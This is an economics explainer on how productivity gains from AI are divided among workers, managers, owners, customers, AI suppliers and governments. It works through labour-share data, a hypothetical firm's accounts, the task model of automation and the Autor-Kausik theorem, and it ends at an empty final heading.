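# Who gains when AI raises productivity: workers, managers and business owners

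## Workers, managers and owners, and how income is split among them

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a firm's productivity when it lets the firm produce more from the same hours of work, which gives the firm extra income to distribute. Some of that income may go to employees as higher pay, some to managers and owners, and some to customers through lower prices. The company that sold the AI will also want a share. Economists have studied how the gains from earlier machines were divided, and most of their methods also apply to AI. The measured evidence comes mainly from the United States and Europe, and much of the best of it concerns robots and ordinary computers, or the first two years after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so each result should be given with its date.

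### Who counts as a worker, a manager or an owner

A worker is an employee with no authority over other people's work. The working class is the narrower group of workers who live mainly on wages and do manual, service or clerical jobs. It includes a payroll clerk but not a software engineer with no subordinates, though both are workers. A manager is an employee with authority over other people's work. Managers often receive part of their pay in shares or bonuses. A capital owner is anyone who receives income from owning a business, shares, equipment or property.

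The first three definitions describe a job and the last describes a source of income, so one person can easily fit two of them. Job titles don't settle the matter either. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (1977), in *Class Structure and Occupation*, sorted people by what they control: investment, the use of equipment, and other people's labour. Owners of large firms control all three and workers control none. Managers sell their own labour, as workers do, but they have a say over equipment and supervise staff. When Wright applied a rough version of this scheme to a 1969 survey of 1,533 working Americans, craftspeople scattered across almost every position: 39% were workers, 38% supervised somebody, 5% worked for themselves and 3% employed others. (The survey asked only whether people supervised anybody as part of the job, so it probably overcounts managers.)

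Self-employed people are the hardest to classify because their income combines pay for their work with a return on their capital. A plumber's earnings, for example, include pay for the plumbing and a return on the van, and nobody records the split. US statisticians assume that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector and count the rest as income from capital. In *Estimating the U.S. Labor Share* (2017), Michael Giandrea and Shawn Sprague of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledged that this method can give absurd results. In 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, the assumed pay of the self-employed exceeded their entire income.

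Managers with large share awards can earn income both as workers and as owners. Dylan Field, chief executive of the design-software company Figma, received $864.4 million in 2025, of which $861.9 million was stock, according to Fortune (2026). The award is pay for work, but any later rise in the share price benefits Field as an owner.

Ordinary employees own capital too, mostly in small amounts. About 58% of US households held shares in 2022, directly or through funds and investment accounts, according to Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023). But in the first quarter of 2026 the poorer half of households by wealth held only 1.1% of the total value of shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The next 40% held 11.6%, according to a companion Federal Reserve series, which leaves about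 87% for the richest tenth. Workplace pension accounts, which the Federal Reserve counts separately, extend further down the wealth distribution. For an employee who earns $60,000 and has $50,000 of shares in such an account, a 5% rise in share prices is worth $2,500 once, while a 5% pay cut costs $3,000 every year.

### Value added, labour share and the wage identity

Value added is a firm's sales minus the goods and services it buys from other firms. For a bakery, this is bread sales minus the cost of flour and electricity. All the income the bakery generates comes out of this amount. Productivity, or output per hour, is value added divided by hours worked, adjusted for price changes when comparing different periods.

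The labour share is the fraction of value added that goes to wages and benefits. In the US nonfarm business sector it was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). "Labour" covers everyone on the payroll, so a chief executive's salary and bonus count alongside a cleaner's wage. The rest of value added includes interest, rent, taxes on production and depreciation, as well as profit. Depreciation is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment and buildings. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, published by the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, DiSalvo and York (2026) calculated that it accounted for nearly 17 cents of every dollar of US gross income in the second quarter of 2026. The labour share can also be measured against net value added, which excludes depreciation. Giandrea and Sprague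 suggest using the net version to ask how far workers share in what the economy can consume, and the gross version to ask whether pay keeps up with productivity.

These quantities fit together in an identity, a statement that is true by definition:

pay per hour = total pay ÷ hours = (total pay ÷ value added) × (value added ÷ hours) = labour share × output per hour

If output per hour rises 10% and the labour share stays the same, average pay per hour rises 10%. If the labour share falls from 60% to 57% at the same time, pay rises only 4.5%. The OECD notes that this arithmetic holds for pay after inflation only if the same price index adjusts both pay and output. Employees spend their wages on rent and food, while their employers may sell machinery or software. When the prices of what firms sell rise more slowly than the prices of what households buy, real pay lags behind productivity even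 if the labour share has not changed.

The identity is true by definition, whether a union won the raise or a labour shortage forced it, so it doesn't explain why the labour share rises or falls. To find out how a particular productivity gain was shared, researchers estimate pass-through, the fraction of the gain that reaches workers as higher pay. They express it either as cents of extra pay per extra dollar of value added or as the percentage rise in pay for each 1% rise in value added per worker, and the two measures are easy to confuse.

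### Where a gain can go

The possible destinations are few:

- Employees in general, as higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours for the same money.
- Managers, through salaries, bonuses and share awards. Between 1978 and 2024, almost all of it before generative AI, the pay of US chief executives grew 1,094% and that of a typical worker 26%, by the count of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement.
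- Owners, as profit, which the firm can pay out or reinvest.
- Customers, who pay less or get a better product for the same price.
- The AI supplier, through subscriptions and usage fees.
- Governments, through taxes on profits, wages and sales.

Whoever first receives a gain may not keep it. Economists call the question of who ends up with a gain or a burden incidence, and they know it best from taxes. An importer pays a tariff but may recover the money from customers through higher prices, or from staff through smaller raises. DiSalvo and York point out that official figures automatically count tariff revenue in the non-labour share, though hardly anyone thinks of it as income for owners. Gains from AI can shift in a similar way. They usually appear first as profit, which competitors, employees or the AI supplier may then draw away over months or years. Measuring how much of the profit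 shifts requires data, ideally comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not.

Studies of how much faster people work with AI do not show how the resulting income is split among workers, managers and owners. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, illustrates this with a well-known study of 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with an AI assistant that predated ChatGPT. Their employer could have used that gain to raise pay, handle more customers, or run the same service with fewer people, and the 15% figure is consistent with all three.

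According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the split depends on competition between sellers, ownership, demand for labour, taxation, collective bargaining and workers' influence over how firms deploy the technology. In *Can the fourth industrial revolution solve the productivity problem?*, Tholen and Westwood (2026) go further, arguing that institutions and policy determine the split and the technology itself does not. They distinguish "zero-sum" productivity, where the gains go to owners, from "positive-sum" productivity, where the workforce shares them. Their article is conceptual, with no new measurements, and it probably understates the technology's role, because a tool that makes every employee a little faster puts different pressures on pay from one that does a whole job alone. Still, a single firm's accounts are enough to show that the gains from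 one technology can be split in many ways.

### One firm, one gain, several outcomes

A hypothetical firm with $10m of revenue spends $2m on materials, so its value added is $8m. Wages for 100 staff come to $6m, or $60,000 each, and equipment and rent cost $1.5m. The remaining $0.5m is profit. The labour share is wages divided by value added, $6m ÷ $8m, or 75%.

The firm now buys an AI subscription for $0.2m a year, and output rises 10% with the same staff. The figures are invented, but the 10% gain is smaller than the 15% in the customer-support study. If the firm can sell the extra output at the old price, revenue rises to $11m. The cost of materials rises in proportion, to $2.2m. Subtracting materials and the subscription leaves value added of $8.6m.

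| $ million | Before AI | Wages fixed | Labour share kept | Staff cut | Prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Materials | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| AI subscription | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value added | 8.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Wages | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.45 | 5.46 | 6.0 |
| Equipment and rent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Profit | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
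| Labour share | 75% | 70% | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| Staff | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| Pay per employee | $60,000 | $60,000 | $64,500 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Suppose first that wages stay the same. All of the extra $0.6m of value added becomes profit, which more than doubles to $1.1m. A 10% rise in output can do this because profit was small to begin with and the large costs, wages and rent, did not change. The labour share drops to 69.8% without any pay cut. The identity gives the same result per hour. If each employee works 2,000 hours a year, value added per hour rises from $40 to $43 while pay stays at $30, so the labour share is again 69.8%.

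To hold the labour share at 75%, the firm would have to pay $6.45m in wages, which means a raise of $4,500 for each employee. This is a 7.5% raise, the same as the rise in value added per employee. Workers would then receive 75 cents of each extra dollar of value added. Measured in percentages, pass-through would be complete, since pay would rise 1% for every 1% of extra value added per worker. The owners would still gain, with profit of $0.65m. But the labour share would be the same if the firm gave ten managers raises of $45,000 each and the other ninety employees no raise.

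If the firm cannot sell 10% more output, it can make the old quantity with 91 people and let nine go. Profit is then $0.84m and the labour share is 70%, almost exactly what it was with fixed wages and no redundancies. The labour share alone therefore does not show whether a firm froze pay or cut jobs. Cutting staff is less profitable than keeping everyone and selling the extra output at the full price, but it becomes more profitable if selling that output would require a price cut of more than about 2.4%. How much the nine workers lose depends on what their next jobs pay, which the firm's accounts do not record.

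Rivals can buy the same software. If competition pushes prices down until profit is back at $0.5m, prices fall by about 5.5% and customers gain the whole $0.6m. The labour share returns to 75%, although no one at the firm gets a raise. Its employees benefit only to the extent that they buy the product.

Owners can do worse when every firm in an industry expands. In a model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that uses AI to produce more than its rivals takes a larger share of what customers spend, but all the firms expand equally, so none gains share. If the same happens in the example firm's industry, and customers spend no more there in total than before, the firm's revenue falls back to $10m while it still pays for more materials and the subscription. Its profit falls to $0.1m, less than before AI. If it dropped the subscription, it would sell the old quantity at the new, lower price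 and lose about $0.4m a year. The paper does not conclude that society as a whole is poorer, because each dollar customers spend now buys more.

If profits are taxed, the government also gains when they rise. At a rate of 20%, for example, it would collect $0.12m of the $0.6m gain in the fixed-wage case. The AI supplier's share depends on how many suppliers there are. With prices and wages unchanged, the firm would break even on AI if the subscription cost $0.8m instead of $0.2m, so a supplier without serious competitors could charge close to that and take nearly all the gain. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* raises this concern about smaller firms, whose margins come to depend on licensing terms they cannot negotiate. The supplier divides its subscription revenue among its own staff, its owners and the firms that sell it chips and electricity.

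## Workers' share of national income, and how far AI explains its fall

Workers in the US nonfarm business sector, which covers about three-quarters of the economy, received 63.9% of the sector's value added in the first quarter of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 their share had fallen to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised that figure from a preliminary 53.0%. Most of the fall happened before generative AI, and economists still disagree about its causes.

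### The American figures

The share hovered around 63% for decades. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, describes how it started to fall in the early 2000s and dropped sharply during the financial crisis. Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%, according to the long series in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. In 2026 it fell below that range, to 53.7% in the first quarter, 52.8% in the second and 52.7% in the third. The Bureau revises these estimates as fuller data arrive. It first put the first quarter at 54.1%, so a change of a few tenths of a percentage point means little.

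Pay after inflation grew over the year, but more slowly than output per hour. In the year to the first quarter, output per hour rose 2.9% and real hourly pay 1.4%, according to preliminary data in Hiring Lab (2026). In the second quarter, real pay was flat or slightly down and profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP, according to calculations by Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, reported in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). The Bureau has since cut its estimate of hourly pay growth in that quarter by another percentage point. In the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.4% and real hourly pay 0.7%, while profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7%.

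In econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein restates the wage identity in terms of growth rates:

growth in labour share ≈ growth in hourly pay − inflation − growth in output per hour

In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 4.2% before inflation and output per hour rose 2.4%, so the labour share fell if the prices firms charge rose by more than 1.8%. Consumer prices, a related but different measure, rose by about 3.5%. Bernstein finds it unusual that the share kept falling while unemployment was low. In most business cycles before 2000, low unemployment helped workers push for higher pay.

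One percentage point of US national income is about $300 billion a year, or nearly $2,000 per worker, the economist Justin Wolfers calculates in Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over*. On that basis, a 5-point fall in workers' share, which Wolfers considers a cautious estimate, costs the average worker $10,000 a year. This assumes the economy would have grown just as large with a higher labour share. Median household income after inflation was still 39% higher in 2024 than in 1984, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026).

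### How much of the fall is a matter of measurement

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees, so its method moves income from labour to capital whenever business owners' incomes grow faster than employees' pay, even if the owners are earning more from their own work. DiSalvo and York estimate that the Bureau now assigns about half of the self-employed's income to capital, up from less than a fifth in 1990. In a 2013 study, Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the decline in labour's share up to that time to this assumption.

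Tax law has also lowered the measured labour share in companies. Owners who work in an ordinary US corporation have a tax reason to take their income as salary. In a "pass-through" company, where profits go directly onto the owners' personal tax returns, they can often pay less tax by calling the same income profit. Many businesses changed to this form after the Tax Reform Act of 1986. In *The rise of pass-throughs and the decline of the labor share*, Matt Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick put the activity back into the legal form it would have had before the reform. This accounted for a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017. This third can't be added to the one from Elsby's study, because the two corrections apply to different series over different years.

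Much of the relabelled income is in professional services, finance and health care, where the owner and the worker are often the same person. Correcting for the relabelling would therefore raise the labour share mainly by adding more of what doctors, lawyers and consultants earn. The official figure already includes top managers' pay, even the stock options they exercise. In a large majority of rich countries, the middle earner's pay has grown more slowly than average pay since the mid-1990s, according to the OECD's *Labour income and productivity* (2021). So the working class's share of national income has probably fallen further than the official labour share.

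Depreciation also affects the measured labour share, because the Bureau divides pay by gross value added, which includes it. Computers and software lose value faster than buildings do. As firms buy more of them, replacing them takes up more of output and the gross labour share falls, even if owners have no more to spend. AI servers should have the same effect. Wolfers subtracted depreciation and got a labour share of 64.3% instead of 54%, which was still low by historical standards.

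DiSalvo and York subtract taxes as well. On their measure, employees received about 69% of net income in the late 1940s, 75% in the 1970s and 68.3% in the second quarter of 2026, and they conclude that labour's share has risen and then fallen back to about where it started. However, a fall in self-employment weakens the comparison with the 1940s. The self-employed, many of them farmers, received about 18% of net income then, against 9% now. When farmers moved into paid jobs, employees' share rose without any fall in capital's share. The income that DiSalvo and York count as unambiguously capital's has risen from about 13% of the total in the late 1940s to 17% in 2000 and 22.6% in 2026.

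| US measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Pay as a share of nonfarm business value added, with an estimate for the self-employed | 63.9% (early 2000) | 52.7% (Q3 2026) |
| Employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income | 58% (1980) | 49.6% (Q3 2026) |
| Employees' pay as a share of income after depreciation and taxes | about 75% (1970s) | 68.3% (Q2 2026) |

The 49.6% in the middle row is a Commerce Department figure reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). All three rows show a fall, but the sizes differ widely. For a more systematic check, the economist Loukas Karabarbounis built six versions of the US series from 1929 to 2022 in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2023). Every version fell after 1946, by between 4.5 and 9.3 percentage points, and the version closest to the Bureau's method fell the most. The official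 series probably exaggerates the decline, but the decline remains under any reasonable method.

### Other rich countries

Workers received 57% of GDP across the EU in 2021, 61.4% in Germany and 59.8% in France, according to Euronews' *Workers' slice of the GDP pie* (2024). These figures cover whole economies, so they are not comparable with the Bureau's.

Whether other countries also saw a fall depends a good deal on the starting year. Karabarbounis found that the labour share fell 6.7 percentage points in the median of 27 countries between 1980 and 2019. Among 57 countries, starting in 1995, the median fall was 2.5 points, and the share rose in at least a quarter of them. The OECD found that pay had fallen behind productivity since the mid-1990s in about two-thirds of its member countries.

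Pak, Pionnier and Schwellnus compared labour shares in 2001 and 2015, leaving out housing, public services, farming and mining. The share fell 5.6% in the United States, 4.2% in Korea, 2.7% in Germany and 1.7% in the UK. It rose 5.6% in France, 7.7% in Italy and 8.2% in Finland. Even the direction of change can depend on the method. Trésor-Economics' *The change in the labour share in value added in advanced economies* (2019) reports that the French share had been broadly stable since the 1990s and the British share had risen.

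French and Italian firms could buy the same computers as American ones, so technology alone can't account for these differences. A rising labour share is not always good for employees. By Bernstein's formula, it also rises when productivity stalls while pay keeps growing, or when profits collapse in a recession.

### Rival explanations

Karabarbounis fits most of the rival explanations into one formula, for a firm that chooses its prices, staff and equipment to make the most profit:

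labour share = [1 ÷ (μ × θ)] × [1 − α^σ × (A ÷ (μ × R))^(σ − 1)]

- μ is the firm's price divided by the cost of making one more unit, so it measures power over customers.
- θ is the value of what one more worker adds divided by the wage, so it measures power over employees.
- α is the weight of capital in production, and automation raises it.
- A is the productivity of capital and R is its cost.
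- σ is the elasticity of substitution, meaning how easily capital can replace labour when their relative price changes.

If σ is 1, the second bracket shrinks to 1 − α. A firm with α = 0.4 and no market power then pays 60% of its income to labour and 40% to capital. Three quite different changes would each reduce labour's part to about 55%:

| Change | Labour | Cost of capital | Profit above all costs |
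|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Automation raises α to 0.45 | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Prices go 10% above cost (μ = 1.1) | 54.5% | 36.4% | 9.1% |
| Workers' output is worth 10% more than their wage (θ = 1.1) | 54.5% | 40% | 5.5% |

To tell these apart, economists have to find out where the share of income that no longer goes to workers went. This is hard because national accounts do not separate the cost of capital from profit above all costs.

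Karabarbounis finds technology the most plausible explanation. US prices of computers and electronics, adjusted for quality, fell 52% between 2001 and 2021, while food prices rose 59%. Cheaper equipment lowers the labour share only if σ is above 1, and most older studies put it below 1. Karabarbounis argues that those studies miss what happens when firms that use a lot of equipment take business from firms that use little. Automation lowers the labour share whatever σ is, because it raises α. In earlier work with Brent Neiman, Karabarbounis attributed about half of the global decline to cheaper equipment and the other half to higher markups.

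The argument about dominant firms centres on markups. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that US firms' average markup over cost rose from about 20% to 60% in four decades. Karabarbounis accepts that markups rose but thinks an increase of that size makes no economic sense. The evidence is better that large firms with low labour shares have gained market share. If a restaurant chain with automated ordering takes customers from local restaurants with more staff per meal, the industry's labour share falls even if each restaurant's own labour share stays the same. That can happen in a highly competitive market, so growing concentration does not prove that firms have more power over prices.

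Trade may have contributed to the fall by letting firms buy labour-intensive parts abroad. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin considered this an important cause in the United States. Standard trade theory predicts that the labour share would then rise in countries with plentiful labour, but it fell in China, India and Mexico. It also fell in industries that trade little across borders. The threat of moving a factory might weaken employees' bargaining position even if the factory stays, and trade statistics would not record this effect.

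There is some evidence for the intuitive explanation that weaker unions reduced the labour share. Germany's Hartz labour-market reforms in the 2000s reduced workers' bargaining power, and the country's labour share then fell faster. In the average OECD country, the proportion of employees with the right to bargain collectively has dropped by about 7 percentage points since the early 2000s. However, the labour share also fell in Belgium and Scandinavia, where that proportion stayed high and fairly stable.

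Some economists point to demography. When the number of workers grows more slowly, fewer new firms start, so more activity takes place in older, larger firms that pay out less of their income as wages. These changes take decades, so they can't explain a drop of one percentage point in two quarters.

Whatever caused the decline in workers' share of income seems to operate within industries. In Karabarbounis's data, the share fell in 16 of 20 US industries between 1987 and 2021, so the move from factories to services explains almost none of the national decline.

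### How much AI could account for

The labour share has fallen 11 percentage points since 2000. Roughly 7 to 10 of those points came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, by which time the share had spent more than a decade mostly between 54% and 57%. Generative AI can have caused at most part of the remaining 1 to 4 points.

Daco told Roytburg (2026) that the productivity gains behind today's margins come from a decade of ordinary automation, tighter hiring after the pandemic and capital spending. *Why your boss loves AI and you hate it* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bank of America's economists also date the productivity surge to around the pandemic. DiSalvo and York find that capital's share of net income made its largest jump in 2020 and 2021. Haver Analytics (2026), an economic data firm whose figures run to the first quarter of 2026, concluded that an AI-driven fall in workers' share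 "hasn't happened yet".

Writing in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed economists found little evidence that the latest fall in the labour share differs from earlier ones. Before 2000 the share typically rose in a recession, declined in the recovery and rose again late in the expansion, and it has so far followed that pattern since 2020. Its decline to 2024 took place almost entirely within industries, as did the declines after 1999 and 2007. But the economists' industry data end in 2024, when AI was much less capable, and the share has fallen by about a point since the first quarter of 2026.

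Some evidence points the other way. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity growth in 2025 was roughly double the previous decade's trend, and he sees this as the first returns on AI investment. In the third quarter of 2026, nonfarm output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% with no increase in hours. Manufacturing output per hour fell slightly over the year, so the gains came from the rest of the economy, including the office work where chatbots and coding assistants are most useful. But the figures would look much the same if companies had hired too many people in 2022 and were now managing with fewer.

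Comparing firms would give better evidence. If AI lowers the labour share, the share should fall more at firms that adopt it than at similar firms that do not, and the gap should open after adoption. The effect should be large in customer support or software and small in construction. Spending on AI, or profit above all costs, should rise as the labour share shrinks, and the fall should remain after correcting for depreciation, tariff revenue and relabelled income. The national labour share alone is a weak test. If it fails to recover later in this expansion, AI might be the reason, but the share also failed to recover after the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

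### Engels' pause

Fortune's Roytburg is among those who see a precedent in Britain's industrial revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen named the early nineteenth century "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the English working class in the 1840s. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen estimated that GDP per worker rose 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. His explanation is that the new machinery increased demand for capital, which was scarce, so its owners earned more. They reinvested their profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise in line with productivity.

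Historians dispute the wage figures and how to interpret them. Gregory Clark's price index gives faster real wage growth than Charles Feinstein's series, which Allen's estimates resemble. Nicholas Crafts, in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), accepted that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than their output, but found that labour's share of national income changed little. Pay roughly kept up with productivity when measured in the prices of the goods that employers sold. Crafts attributed slow wage growth to slow productivity growth.

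The United States has experienced both patterns. From the early 1970s to 2000, real hourly pay lagged behind output per hour almost entirely because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what businesses produced, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This resembles Crafts's account of Britain. Since 2000 the labour share itself has fallen, as in Allen's account. Between the end of 2019 and 2026, hourly wages rose 3% after inflation and profits rose 50%, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation that Bernstein quotes in econjared.

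## How automation can raise output but not wages

Pay per hour equals the labour share times output per hour, so automation that shrinks the labour share can still raise pay if output per hour grows enough. If the labour share falls from 60% to 57%, output per hour must rise by more than 5.3% (60 ÷ 57 = 1.053) for the average wage to rise. By the same arithmetic, the fall in the US labour share since 2000 required 21% more output per hour to keep average pay level, measured in the prices of what firms sell, and American productivity has grown by much more than that. Whether a particular machine raises average pay depends on how much it saves and how much work it takes from people.

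### The task model

In the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, labour's share of income is fixed, so wages keep pace with productivity whatever the technology, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI and jobs*. Later models let the share change when capital became cheaper or better. In *Automation*, a review of this research, Restrepo (2023) argues that these models still leave out how a welding robot or a payroll program takes over a specific piece of work that people used to do.

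Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the task model to describe how automation can raise output but not wages. Making a car involves many tasks, such as designing it, buying parts and welding them. For each task, a firm uses people or a machine, whichever costs less. The cost of labour is the hourly wage divided by how much of the task a worker completes in an hour. If nobody has invented a suitable machine, the firm has to use people. Automation happens when a machine that can do the task more cheaply becomes available and firms switch to it. The machine then replaces people completely in that task, though their jobs may include other tasks.

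An example with round numbers shows the effect on wages. An economy needs 100 equally important tasks, and spending on each is always 1% of income. People do 60 of them and machines 40, so the labour share is 60%. Engineers then invent machines for three of the 60 tasks. Two things happen to the average wage:

- Workers now receive 57% of income instead of 60%. If output did not change, the average wage would fall 5%. This is the displacement effect.
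- The three tasks cost less than before, so the economy produces more with the same people and machines. This is the productivity effect, and it raises the wage.

The size of the productivity effect depends on R, which is labour's cost of doing a task divided by the machine's cost. Restrepo gives the saving on each automated task as

saving = [1 − R^(λ − 1)] ÷ (1 − λ)

where λ measures how easily firms can make up for less of one task by doing more of another. At λ = 0 they cannot do so at all, and the formula gives the fraction of the cost that the machine saves. At λ = 1, the case in the example, it becomes the natural logarithm of R. While the number of machines is fixed, the change in the wage is then roughly

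change in wage ≈ (3 ÷ 100) × ln R − (3 ÷ 60)

The productivity effect depends on how good the machines are, but the displacement effect does not. The table gives exact results, first for a fixed stock of machines and then for the longer run, when firms can build as many machines as they want at a constant cost.

| Machine's cost compared with labour's | Output per worker, fixed stock | Wage, fixed stock | Output per worker, long run | Wage, long run |
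|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | +0.5% | −4.5% | +6.5% | +1.2% |
| Half | +1.9% | −3.2% | +9.2% | +3.7% |
| A fifth | +4.8% | −0.5% | +14.6% | +8.8% |
| A tenth | +7.0% | +1.6% | +18.8% | +12.9% |

If the stock of machines is fixed, the average wage rises only once the new machines can do the work for about a sixth of what people cost. In the long run, the wage rises in every row. If anyone can build more machines at the same cost, competition keeps owners from earning more than that cost, and the whole saving reaches customers as lower prices. The customers in this economy are the workers, so their pay buys more. How long the wage stays down therefore depends on how quickly firms can add capital. Data centres and power plants take years to build, so AI's effect on wages could remain between the two cases for some time.

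The favourable long-run result applies only to the average wage of identical workers. In Restrepo's version of the model, groups of workers have different skills, and a displaced group's wages can fall permanently if its members cannot move to other tasks and automation's cost savings are modest. Those who do move compete with the workers already doing those tasks, so some of the wage loss spreads to workers whose tasks machines cannot do.

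Output per worker is a poor measure of how much a machine improves production. In the first row it rises 6.5% in the long run, but the new machines cut the total cost of production by only about 0.7%. Most of the extra output comes from having more machines, which somebody has to pay for. Restrepo similarly argues that if one firm sells more per employee than a rival that pays the same wages, it uses more capital or more skilled staff and may be no more productive.

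The task model also explains why automation lowers an adopting firm's labour share whether or not capital is generally a good substitute for labour. The most favourable case for labour is one where the three machines are free and doing more of one task cannot make up for doing less of another. Even then, at unchanged wages, the firm's labour cost falls from 60 to 57 and its total cost from 100 to 97, so the labour share falls from 60% to 58.8%. Restrepo cautions that it is harder to tell whether the labour share of a whole economy would rise or fall, because wages change and spending moves between industries. In this extreme case, wages would eventually rise 5.3% and the national labour share would return to 60%.

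### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for technologies that displace workers but save little. A self-checkout till is a good example. Customers scan their own shopping, and the shop saves part of a cashier's wage but has to buy and supervise the machine, so the total cost of selling groceries barely changes. The first row of the table shows this kind of automation. Workers lose exactly as many tasks as they do to a machine that works at a tenth of their cost, but they gain almost nothing from cheaper goods.

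One consequence is that wages have more to fear from AI that is slightly cheaper than people than from AI that is vastly cheaper. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), a guest commentary, makes this argument after Jack Dorsey announced that the payments company Block would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because of AI. It concludes that automation could be good for workers, but only if AI vastly outperforms them. Headcounts like Block's measure displacement. They give no clue about the saving, because a firm will replace staff with AI to save 5% as well as to save 90%. (The argument changes if AI can do nearly every task, since displaced workers then have few tasks left to move to.)

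Wages also depend on whether firms pass the saving on to customers. A firm that cuts its costs by 90% and has no serious rivals can keep its prices unchanged and take the gain as profit. Workers who lose their tasks may also lose a wage premium if they were earning more than they could elsewhere.

### New tasks

Technology also creates new work, such as writing software and checking chatbots' answers for errors. In the task model, new tasks that only people can do have the opposite effect to displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect and show that new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour.

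In the 100-task economy, new tasks for people would have to account for about 7% of all spending to raise the labour share from 57% back to 60%. That is more than twice the 3% of spending on the tasks that people lost, because spending on new tasks comes out of spending on everything else, including the 57 tasks that people still do.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used US industry data to estimate how quickly technology was taking tasks from people (displacement) and creating new ones for them (reinstatement). They attributed the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They could not observe tasks directly and inferred most of this from industries' labour shares. A rise in firms' power over prices would also lower the labour share, so they could have counted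 its effect as automation. Their data predate generative AI.

No model can forecast new tasks well, and Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no academic work that systematically predicts which occupations AI will create. Most forecasts therefore count the tasks AI can take over but not the tasks it may create, which biases them towards pessimism about wages.

### Autor and Kausik's theorem

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that in rich countries a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than lower them, though many people treat it as a bad sign for wages.

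Write s for the labour share, k for capital per hour worked and y for output per hour. Autor and Kausik treat s as a feature of the technology in use. More automated technologies have a lower s. They assume constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as much labour and capital produce twice as much output. Output per hour then depends only on k and s, and the wage is

w = s × y(k, s)

Lowering the labour share s reduces the wage w by giving workers a smaller fraction of output, but it can also raise the wage because the more automated technology may produce more. Workers would receive nothing if s were 0, and if s were 1 they would receive everything but work without machines. The wage is often highest at a labour share between these extremes, where a further 1% fall in the share raises output per hour by 1%. More automation raises wages until the labour share falls to that level, and lowers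 them after that.

Once k is known, only s can vary, so the theorem's first part concludes that the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on k. The second part shows that there is exactly one such point between 0 and 1, provided that at least one point satisfies the condition above and output responds to s in a suitably curved way. Otherwise the best labour share for workers could be 1, and any automation would hurt them. The theorem doesn't determine which side of the peak a real country is on, so Autor and Kausik turned to data.

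They fitted a standard production function to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019, and for Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the UK from 1995 to 2020 or 2021. All the data predate ChatGPT. They estimated that the labour share in every country was above the level that would maximise wages, so a small fall in the share would raise the average wage. The effect was smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark. For the United States, they estimated that a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) raises the average wage by 2.40%, with a standard error of 0.04. They consider this their most reliable figure because it uses 66 years of data, compared with 26 for most other countries.

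Autor and Kausik split past wage growth into three parts: general productivity growth, growth in capital per hour, and the change in the labour share. The US labour share fell by about 0.1% a year, which accounted for 15.7% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries the labour share rose by 0.06% a year, and by their estimate this held wage growth back by 6.1%.

### Testing the premises

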